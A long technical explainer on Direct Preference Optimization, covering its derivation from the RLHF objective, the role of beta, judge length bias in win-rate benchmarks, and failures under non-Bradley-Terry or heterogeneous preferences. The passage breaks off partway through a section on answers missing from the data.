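# Direct Preference Optimization as a Baseline: Where It Works and Where Long Training or Noisy Data Degrade It

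## What preference tuning does and how it is measured

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. It is a form of preference tuning, which developers apply after a model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions, to make its answers more helpful, safer or better suited to a task. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of open models still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert names Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 as recent examples, and judges that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. Researchers also compare newer preference losses against DPO, so its weaknesses matter even to people who never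 train with it.

### From tokens to preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.18. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

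Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on good example answers written by people or generated by a stronger model. Training raises the probability of each token in those answers. SFT teaches the model to answer a question, where the raw model might just continue it. But SFT needs good answers to copy, and it doesn't directly show the model which plausible-looking answers to avoid.

Comparisons ease both problems. Many people who could not write a decent poem can pick the better of two. Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

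Lambert gives a simple example of a preference pair in *Lecture 8* of the same course. The prompt asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. A developer samples an answer and gets "the ocean covers most of our planet, a restless sheet of salt water". The developer then removes the lowercase instruction, samples again, and gets nearly the same description with ordinary capital letters. A few lines of code check for capitals, and the lowercase answer becomes the chosen one and the capitalized answer the rejected one. Both are added to the training set as one record, along with the original prompt, including the lowercase instruction.

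Most pairs cannot be tested mechanically in this way. Instead, a human labeller or a strong model reads two answers and picks the better one. Some labelling interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually reduce the response to a single bit before training. "Chosen" therefore means only that an answer was judged better than the other one in the pair, and both may be wrong or both excellent.

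To learn from such records, one needs a rule that connects labels to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every answer to a given prompt has a hidden numerical reward r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

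Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 2.2 gives about 90%, and doubling the gap to 4.4 gives just under 99%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, which the derivation of DPO uses.

The model approximates real preferences. If labellers as a group favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no scores for A, B and C can reproduce that pattern. Lambert lists such circular preferences as one departure from the theory, and also notes that preferences can drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

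### RLHF and the KL penalty

RLHF turns pairs into a better policy by a longer route than DPO. An early example is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), whose authors trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The recipe has three steps:

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Train the model on example answers. The result is the SFT model.
2. Reward modelling. Sample pairs of answers from the SFT model, ask people to label them, and train a separate network, the reward model, to give each answer a number. Training looks for the numbers that make the observed labels most probable under the Bradley-Terry formula.
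3. Reinforcement learning. Let the policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, write new answers. Score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

The reward model learned from answers that the SFT model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar answers and may be badly wrong for very different ones. Without some restraint, reinforcement learning tends to move the policy towards whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues also mention the danger that the policy collapses onto a few high-scoring answers.

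The standard restraint is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen model, the reference policy, which is normally the SFT model. To estimate it, sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's for each, and average. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the trained policy always gives one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The RLHF objective is then:

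maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Beta (β) sets the price of moving. A large beta keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one lets it chase reward.

All this takes a lot of compute. In the summarization experiments, the policy, the reward model and the value function (a network that predicts reward for the reinforcement learning algorithm) were all the same size. The frozen SFT model, which serves as the reference for the penalty, brings the total to four large networks, and the policy also has to generate text throughout training. DPO replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with a single classification loss on the pairs, and needs only the policy and the reference.

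### Steps, epochs and the origin of the data

At each training step, the optimizer computes the loss on a small batch of examples and shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. For a dataset of 64,000 pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback (a well-known set of AI-rated answers), an epoch takes 500 steps with batches of 128. After the first epoch, training on a fixed dataset repeats pairs the model has already seen.

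The source of the answers matters as much as how often the model sees them. Offline data are pairs collected once, before training, while on-policy answers are sampled from the current model during training. The reinforcement learning step of RLHF is on-policy by design, while the original form of DPO uses offline data. Lambert points out that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for answers from the current family of models. Pairs sampled from the SFT model are strictly on-policy only at the first step of DPO, and they become further off-policy as training moves the policy away from the SFT model.

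### Win rates and the pull of length

Most prompts have no single right answer, so researchers usually evaluate preference tuning with more preference judgments. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a fixed opponent's. Human judges are slow and expensive, so the judge is usually another language model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists three such tests among the benchmarks for DPO. The tests differ enough that their scores are not interchangeable.

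AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and outputs a probability of preferring the model's. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, so a model scores exactly 50% against itself. Arena-Hard-Auto, from *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), uses 500 difficult prompts filtered from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models. Its judge grades each pair of answers twice, once in each order, on a five-point scale. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions. The survey lists it under win rates, which it can produce, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores out of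 ten for its own model variants, averaged over 160 turns.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge of model responses against about 3,000 votes from 58 skilled labellers, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the humans ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. Model judges are therefore likely to be least reliable for comparing two preference losses, because policies that start from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs are likely to be closely matched.

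Judges also tend to favour long answers. One version of GPT-4 Turbo had an AlpacaEval win rate of 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to give as much detail as possible. On Arena-Hard-Auto, asking for more detail raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5.

Two results suggest that much of judge models' preference for longer answers is not about quality. Longer answers are no doubt sometimes better, and people like them too, which is why AlpacaEval at first did not control for length. But in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles and found that the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. When they held every summary to a tenth of its article's length,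 the figure fell to 57%. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, when human annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

The bias varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested it by padding answers with filler. Three judges, including Llama, tended to prefer the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude tended to prefer the unpadded version. A win rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was the judge.

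The common way to correct for length is with a regression. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate, as if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the win rate varies less between concise and detailed answers, from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rises from 0.94 to 0.98. Length can still affect the corrected score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a single 8-billion-parameter model moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed. Since DPO tends to make answers longer, an uncorrected win rate can overstate how much it improves them.

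The order of the two responses also affects the verdict. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries of controlled length and allowed no ties, verdicts flipped in 24% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard-Auto does, at least keeps the order from favoring one model.

Benchmarks with exact answers don't need a judge. GSM8K, the most common in this literature after the chat tests, has 7,473 training and 1,319 test problems, all school-level math word problems, and a program checks whether the final number is right. The score may also depend on how the answer is formatted. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the program required the expected format and 62.9% when it accepted the number anywhere in the response. Scores also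 vary by chance, and with 1,319 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

### What a baseline must offer

A baseline is the method a new one must beat to be worth adopting. It should take little enough compute for every research group to run, and give similar results each time it is run with the same settings. It should also perform well enough that an improvement over it matters. The main argument for DPO as a baseline is that it takes little compute, since it needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. Its predictability depends a good deal on the data and the length of training.

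The comparison also has to be fair. Li ran about 240 training runs in one codebase, holding the model family, data, optimizer and learning-rate schedule fixed so that only the loss differed among the offline methods. For the DPO variants, Li used five random seeds each and a stricter significance threshold, because nineteen comparisons at the usual 5% level would produce about one spurious difference. Under those conditions, no variant beat plain DPO by a significant margin. Li later discovered that a software fault had made supposedly different seeds give identical runs, and had to repeat part of the work to see the real variation.

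Using the same learning rate for every method isolates the effect of the loss, but it disadvantages any method that works best at a different rate. The alternative is to give every method, including the baseline, the same budget for finding its own settings. If researchers try ten learning rates for a new loss but only the default for DPO, the gap in results may come from the search.

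## How the DPO loss works

In RLHF, reinforcement learning searches for the policy that best balances reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. In theory, this search is unnecessary because a short formula gives the best policy for any reward. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO by inverting that formula, which gives the reward for which a given policy would be best. Training then adjusts the policy until that reward predicts the preference labels well.

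### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the policy's probability of an answer y, and π_ref(y) for the reference policy's. Both parts of the RLHF objective are averages over answers sampled from the policy, so they combine into one:

maximize: average of [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

Changing the sign and dividing by beta gives a minimization with the same best policy:

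minimize: average of log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) )

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The only obstacle is that the denominator's values, added up over all possible answers, don't come to 1, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that. Since Z doesn't depend on the policy, the division only shifts the objective by a constant. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is:

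π_best(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To get the best policy's probability for each answer, the reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose only two answers are possible, A with reward 0.2 and B with reward 0, and the reference policy gives each 50%. With beta at 0.1, A's factor is e² (about 7.4) and B's is 1, so the best policy gives A 88%. With beta at 1, A's factor is about 1.22, and A gets 55%.

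The formula settles what reinforcement learning is looking for, but nobody can compute it for a real language model. Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ answers of 200 tokens. The formula also still needs a reward. Both problems go away if one solves it for the reward instead:

r(y) = β log(π_best(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The reward is now a function of the policy, and its first term is called the implicit reward. This term is positive for answers that are more probable under the policy than under the reference policy, and negative for answers that are less probable. Any policy has an implicit reward relative to a reference, which is why Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

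The second term still contains Z, but Z depends only on the prompt, and both answers in a pair share a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so β log Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(π_best(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π_best(B)/π_ref(B)) )

In the two-answer example with beta at 0.1, the log ratios are 0.57 for A and −1.43 for B. They differ by 2, and multiplying by 0.1 recovers the true reward gap of 0.2 without using Z.

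The last step is to put the policy in training where the unknown best policy stands, and look for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. RLHF fits its reward model in the same way. For each pair, the quantity to minimize is:

loss = −log σ(margin)

margin = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

DPO averages this loss over the dataset. Computing it takes four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference.

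Rafailov and colleagues prove that a reward in this form is no less flexible than a separate reward model, as long as the reference policy gives every answer some probability. Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt produce the same preferences and the same best policy, and exactly one reward in each such family can be written as a log ratio. The proof doesn't cover whether DPO and RLHF reach the same policy from a finite dataset. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat the task as ordinary binary classification and show that the same substitution works with other standard classification losses in place of the logistic loss.

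### The implicit reward as a judge of answers

The implicit reward can also rank answers that were not in the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with an explicit reward model, which computes a score from the network's internal representation of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Across six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward was usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated test answers. It did as well or better on math and code, which were absent from the training data.

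Their explanation is that the implicit reward is tied to particular tokens. Raising the probability of one answer may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it.

A policy can also learn to rank answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs in which the chosen answer was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to its start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the policy wrote no correct cycles.

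Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. If the reference policy writes a correct answer one time in a billion, the trained policy may still almost never write one.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is:

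gradient = −β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected) ]

The optimizer steps against the gradient, so the first term in the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and the second pushes the probability of the rejected answer down. The same weight, σ(−margin), scales both pushes. It is the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong ordering of the pair, so it is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrong by a wide margin and close to 0 when it ranks the pair right by a wide margin. The reference policy affects only this weight, because its probabilities never change. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

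Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has made the chosen answer 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the rejected answer one-twentieth as probable. The log ratios are +2 and −3, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin is 0.5, the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474, and the weight is about 0.378.

Now suppose that the chosen answer has become 148 times *less* probable and the rejected answer 22,000 times less probable. The log ratios are −5 and −10, so the margin is again 0.5. The loss and the weight depend only on the margin, so they are the same as before. But this policy has moved probability away from both answers and towards others outside the pair. A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the chosen answers are becoming more probable. Lambert shows a run of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widens while the probability of the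 chosen answers drifts down.

The next table shows a pair going from badly ranked to well ranked. The second column is the difference between the two log ratios before multiplying by beta.

| Margin | Log-ratio gap at beta 0.1 | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −20 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
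| 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The weight shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so for a pair with one fixed label, a larger margin always lowers the loss and no finite margin minimizes it. Tang and colleagues note that when a model can separate the data perfectly, the logistic loss keeps pushing the predictions towards infinity, whereas a squared loss has a target value and pulls the margin back if it overshoots.

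Conflicting labels for the same pair would keep the margin from growing indefinitely. If 60% of labellers preferred one answer and 40% the other, and the dataset contained all their votes, the loss would be lowest at a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But preference datasets usually record one verdict per pair, which has the same effect as a unanimous vote. In practice, the margin stops growing because training ends, the learning rate falls, or other pairs pull the same parameters the opposite way.

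Large gaps are also easier to reach than the table may suggest, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both answers have 200 tokens, a gap of 50 requires each token's probability to change by only about 13% on average, up in one answer and down in the other.

### The training loop and its cost

DPO training starts with two copies of the SFT model. One becomes the policy and the other stays frozen as the reference. If the SFT model behind the dataset isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend making a reference policy by fine-tuning on the chosen answers first. Each step then goes as follows:

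1. Take a batch of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used 64 by default.
2. Run the policy over each prompt with its chosen answer, and again with its rejected answer. Add up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens.
3. Do the same with the reference policy, or look up stored values.
4. Compute the margins, the loss and the gradient, and update the policy.

Lambert's version implements the core of the loss in four lines of code. The original paper's defaults were a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6, with beta raised to 0.5 for summarization.

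Since neither the reference policy nor the dataset changes, a developer can compute the reference log-probabilities once before training, store two numbers per pair, and then remove the reference model from memory. Lambert estimates that this reduces peak memory by about half. That seems high when training all of a model's parameters with Adam, the most common optimizer, because gradients and optimizer state make the trained copy take several times as much memory as a frozen one. The estimate is more plausible when training updates only a small set of added parameters.

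Processing an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one, because a language model can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel. RLHF usually uses the algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO), and *ReaL* (2024), which describes a system for speeding it up, counts six operations in each round. The policy generates answers; the reward model, value network and reference policy each process them; and then the policy and value network each take a training step.

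| Part | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | Trained |
| Reference policy | Processes every new answer | Processes the dataset once |
| Reward model | Trained first, then scores every new answer | None |
| Value network | Trained alongside the policy | None |
| Writing of new answers | In every round | None |
| Preference pairs | Train the reward model | Train the policy |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes about 60% of PPO's compute to generating answers, so DPO, which skips this step, saves more than its smaller number of models suggests. *Efficient RLHF* (2023), which aims to reduce PPO's memory use, omitted full-parameter PPO experiments because of their "extreme cost". DPO should also take less engineering time, since its training loop is close to that of SFT. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) rates DPO as more efficient in compute, speed and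 engineering effort, but adds that training without newly generated answers may limit exploration and hurt quality.

DPO's memory advantage is smaller over newer algorithms. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the value network with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. When a program can check the answers, as in math, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either, and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) counts two models, the same as DPO. GRPO still has to generate new answers at every step. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that DPO needs a finished preference dataset. A team that has to generate and label its own pairs does much of the sampling before training starts.

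### What beta does

DPO inherits beta from the RLHF objective. With a fixed reward, as in the two-answer example, a larger beta puts the ideal solution closer to the reference model. People often treat beta as a limit on how far the policy can move, and Lambert describes the dataset and beta as fixing the final distance. But a real DPO run stops short of the ideal solution, which may lie at infinity when each pair has only one label, and the DPO loss has no KL term to limit how far the policy moves during training.

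Beta sets the scale of the margin in the loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes this role from beta's other role as the coefficient on the KL penalty. A log-ratio gap of 20 gives a margin of 2 when beta is 0.1, and a gap of 4 gives the same margin when beta is 0.5. A larger beta therefore makes the gradient weight fade after less movement from the reference model. This slows further movement but does not stop it, and it acts only on the answers in the dataset.

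Tang and colleagues make the braking effect visible with an approximation for small log-ratio gaps g:

loss ≈ 0.693 − βg/2 + β²g²/8

The middle term favours ranking the pair correctly, and the last term pulls the gap back towards zero. KL divergence has a similar squared effect, but on answers sampled from the current policy. The two effects are fairly similar while the policy is near the reference, but can differ more as it moves away.

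Tang and colleagues then trained summarization models for 20,000 steps at a range of betas and measured the KL divergence during training. Low-beta runs tended to diverge further, but the checkpoints from different betas overlapped, so a developer could often reach a given divergence with more than one beta by stopping at a different time.

Adding the missing KL term directly tests whether the DPO loss already enforces the KL constraint. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) trained summarization models with plain DPO and with DPO plus a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples. The penalty lowered the final KL divergence from 44.9 to 27.1 at 1.4 billion parameters and from 69.0 to 49.0 at 2.8 billion. If the DPO loss already enforced the constraint, the penalty should have made little difference.

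Beta also affects the speed of training because it multiplies the whole gradient. At the first step every margin is zero, so the slope of the loss with respect to the log-ratio gap has magnitude β/2, and halving beta halves the first update under plain gradient descent. A smaller beta therefore slows the policy's movement, even though it also weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

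Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the result on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate. At the smallest betas the policy barely left the reference. KL divergence reached 0.83 per token at a beta of 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01. Kruzhilov explains the hump by supposing that training on a pair effectively stops once the slope drops below some small tolerance τ. The log-ratio gap at that point is:

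gap = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1)

If beta is below 2τ, the slope is under the tolerance from the start and the policy doesn't move. The gap peaks at a beta of about 4.6τ and then declines. In these experiments τ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near 0.003. The common default of 0.1 is far above that, in the range where a larger beta does go with less movement. Adam also hides much of the effect because it rescales updates by recent gradient size, although Kruzhilov still saw the policy stall at very small betas with this type of optimizer. The usual reading is therefore a fair rule of thumb at ordinary settings, but beta doesn't set a limit on how far the policy moves.

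DPO losses are not comparable between runs with different betas. Kruzhilov trained one model with a beta of 0.01 and another with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical because both reached similar margins, but the same margin requires twice the log-ratio gap at the lower beta. The KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates differed by about 14 points. The same setup on a second dataset gave a tenfold difference in KL. When someone tries several betas, the lowest loss is therefore a poor guide to which policy is better.

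Dividing the loss by beta removes beta's effect on training speed and leaves the ideal solution unchanged. This makes beta easier to interpret but doesn't by itself improve the model. Kruzhilov found no significant difference in benchmark scores between the two versions over eight pairs of runs with matched learning rates. With either version, measuring how far a policy has moved requires sampling answers from it and computing the KL divergence.

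## When DPO and RLHF should agree

In theory, DPO and RLHF arrive at the same policy when they learn from the same preference pairs. If that were always true, developers would lose nothing by skipping reinforcement learning. RLHF fits its reward model by minimizing a logistic loss, and DPO fits its implicit reward by minimizing the same loss. The implicit reward can express any reward, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the policy, and every policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward. So if both methods reach the minimum of the loss, they find the same reward and therefore the same policy.

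The argument needs four premises:

1. The preferences follow one reward through the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The pairs cover the answers that the policy could give.
3. The model can represent the ideal policy.
4. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

None of these conditions holds exactly for a real language model. Whether DPO and RLHF still agree depends on how badly each condition fails and whether the failure harms RLHF as well as DPO.

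DPO can match RLHF run on a reward model fitted to the same pairs without matching the best policy for what people really want. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO matches this form of RLHF whenever the fit has a finite solution, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. With such a fit, DPO and RLHF make the same mistake if people's preferences follow no single reward.

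### Preferences that don't add up

The Bradley-Terry model turns each preference into a reward gap, and these gaps must add up. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each of those preferences corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, so the gap between A and C must be about 4.4, and labellers should prefer A to C almost 99% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 90% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three preferences exactly, even though the order A, B, C is consistent. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit predicts about 84% for A over B, 84% for B over C and 96% for A over C.

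Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch. They convert each preference into log-odds (the gap it implies between two answers), add the log-odds around a triangle of three answers, square the sum, and average over random triangles. The result, the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. The lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, plus a term for the network's limited capacity. A larger network can shrink the capacity term but not the triangle-curl.

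Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so the theory doesn't yet give a figure for any real dataset. In the example, the fit gets the strength of each preference wrong but the order right, which is a fairly mild failure. A separate reward model that also scores each answer with one number has the same problem.

### An answer that always wins

The more serious objection from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues concerns preferences that are too consistent. If people always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match that 100% preference only with an infinite reward gap. The best policy for that reward gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. The KL penalty is still in the objective, but a finite penalty can't offset an infinite reward gap.

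People rarely agree completely on which answer is better, but a dataset with one label per pair makes it look as if they do. Even with three independent labels per pair, an answer that 80% of people prefer will win all three about half the time. An answer that appears only once, as the rejected one, has no wins, and the DPO loss is lowest when its probability is zero.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on a problem with three answers, A, B and C, and one label for each pair. A beat both B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy with three adjustable numbers for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on A at every beta they tried.

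Their reply is identity preference optimization (IPO). Where RLHF maximizes a reward, IPO maximizes the chance that the policy's answer beats an answer drawn from the data, minus the same KL penalty. A chance of winning can't exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. Log-odds have no such ceiling. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.6% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 73%. As with DPO, the objective reduces to a loss on pairs:

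IPO loss = (gap − 1/(2β))²

gap = log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The squared loss is smallest when the gap equals a target value. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, so gaps of 2 and 8 have the same loss. The next table compares the ideal policies when there are only two answers, the reference policy gives each a 50% probability, and people always prefer the same one.

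| Beta | Winner's probability under DPO | Winner's probability under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

IPO restores beta's effect, but it doesn't always keep the policy close to the reference model. With beta at 0.1, the usual default for DPO, IPO gives almost the same result as DPO in this tiny example. The same target is much more restrictive for long answers. If both answers have 200 tokens, a gap of 5 requires each token's probability to change by only a little over 1% on average.

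The original IPO paper supports the method with theory and toy problems, not language model experiments. In later summarization experiments, IPO did stay closer to the reference policy than DPO at the same beta.

In theory, a separate reward model has the same infinite solution as DPO, because it minimizes the same loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models avoid this solution in practice because they fit the data imperfectly. Developers regularize them, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty can still counterbalance the scores. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. It is protected mainly because real runs end long before any margin becomes infinite, so the toy result overstates the danger of a short run on a large model.

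### People with different tastes

Collecting many labels per pair would remove the false certainty. It would also expose disagreement, and when people each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, their combined preferences don't generally follow a single one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) studies what DPO learns from such a mixture, taking the best policy to be the one with the highest average reward across people, minus the KL penalty. DPO instead ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a random alternative from the dataset. The ranking therefore depends on how the alternatives were collected.

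Their example has two equally common types of people and three answers:

| Answer | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B has the highest average reward. But a vote only records which answer a person prefers, so type 2's very strong preference for B counts for little more than type 1's weaker preference for A. B beats A just 50.2% of the time, while A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52%. A therefore gains on B as C appears more often in the data. If A and B are sampled equally often, DPO ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and A first when C makes up 4%.

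The two Borda counts are very close in this example, so it shows that a flip can happen, not how often. Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each of the four possible replies among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average reward was highest for "not at all likely", but the Borda count put first a reply that was only the second or third choice of each group. A moderate change in how often each reply served as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The calculation used survey data and no language model, but disagreement of that kind could plausibly arise in labels on political or personal questions.

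The dependence on sampling remains even with infinitely many labels and full coverage of the answers, so more data doesn't help. IPO and a separate reward model don't help either, because IPO optimizes the Borda count directly and the reward model pools the same votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the learned policy. For both RLHF and DPO, this ratio can be exponentially large in a scale parameter of the Bradley-Terry model, or unbounded, depending on how the pairs were sampled.

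Doing better requires knowing something about who gave which label, because anonymous labels don't determine the average reward. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to the DPO loss that needs two comparisons from each labeller. If every type of person labels every pair, they can construct a loss that finds the right policy given enough data, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no loss of this direct kind can use the other pairs.

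One shared reward is a reasonable approximation where people mostly agree on what makes a good answer, such as whether a summary is accurate, but a poor one for matters of taste or politics. Using a single AI judge for all the labels avoids mixing different people's preferences, but the dataset then reflects only that judge's preferences, and a judge that always gives the same verdict on a given pair brings back the problem of answers that always win.

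### Answers missing from the data

According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the DPO loss has exactly one best policy if the number of possible answers is finite and each has some chance of appearing in a pair. Real datasets come nowhere near covering all possible answers. A set of 64,000 pairs contains at most 128,000 answers, a tiny fraction of those possible for even a single prompt.

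In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to show how much the log ratios can vary without changing the loss. They consider a table with a row for every pair and a column for every possible answer. Each row has +1 under the chosen answer, −1 under the rejected one, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying a row by the list of all log ratios gives the gap for that pair. The loss depends only on these gaps, so any change to the log ratios that keeps every gap the same doesn't change the loss. Such changes form the table's null space, which is very large because the table has vastly more columns than rows.

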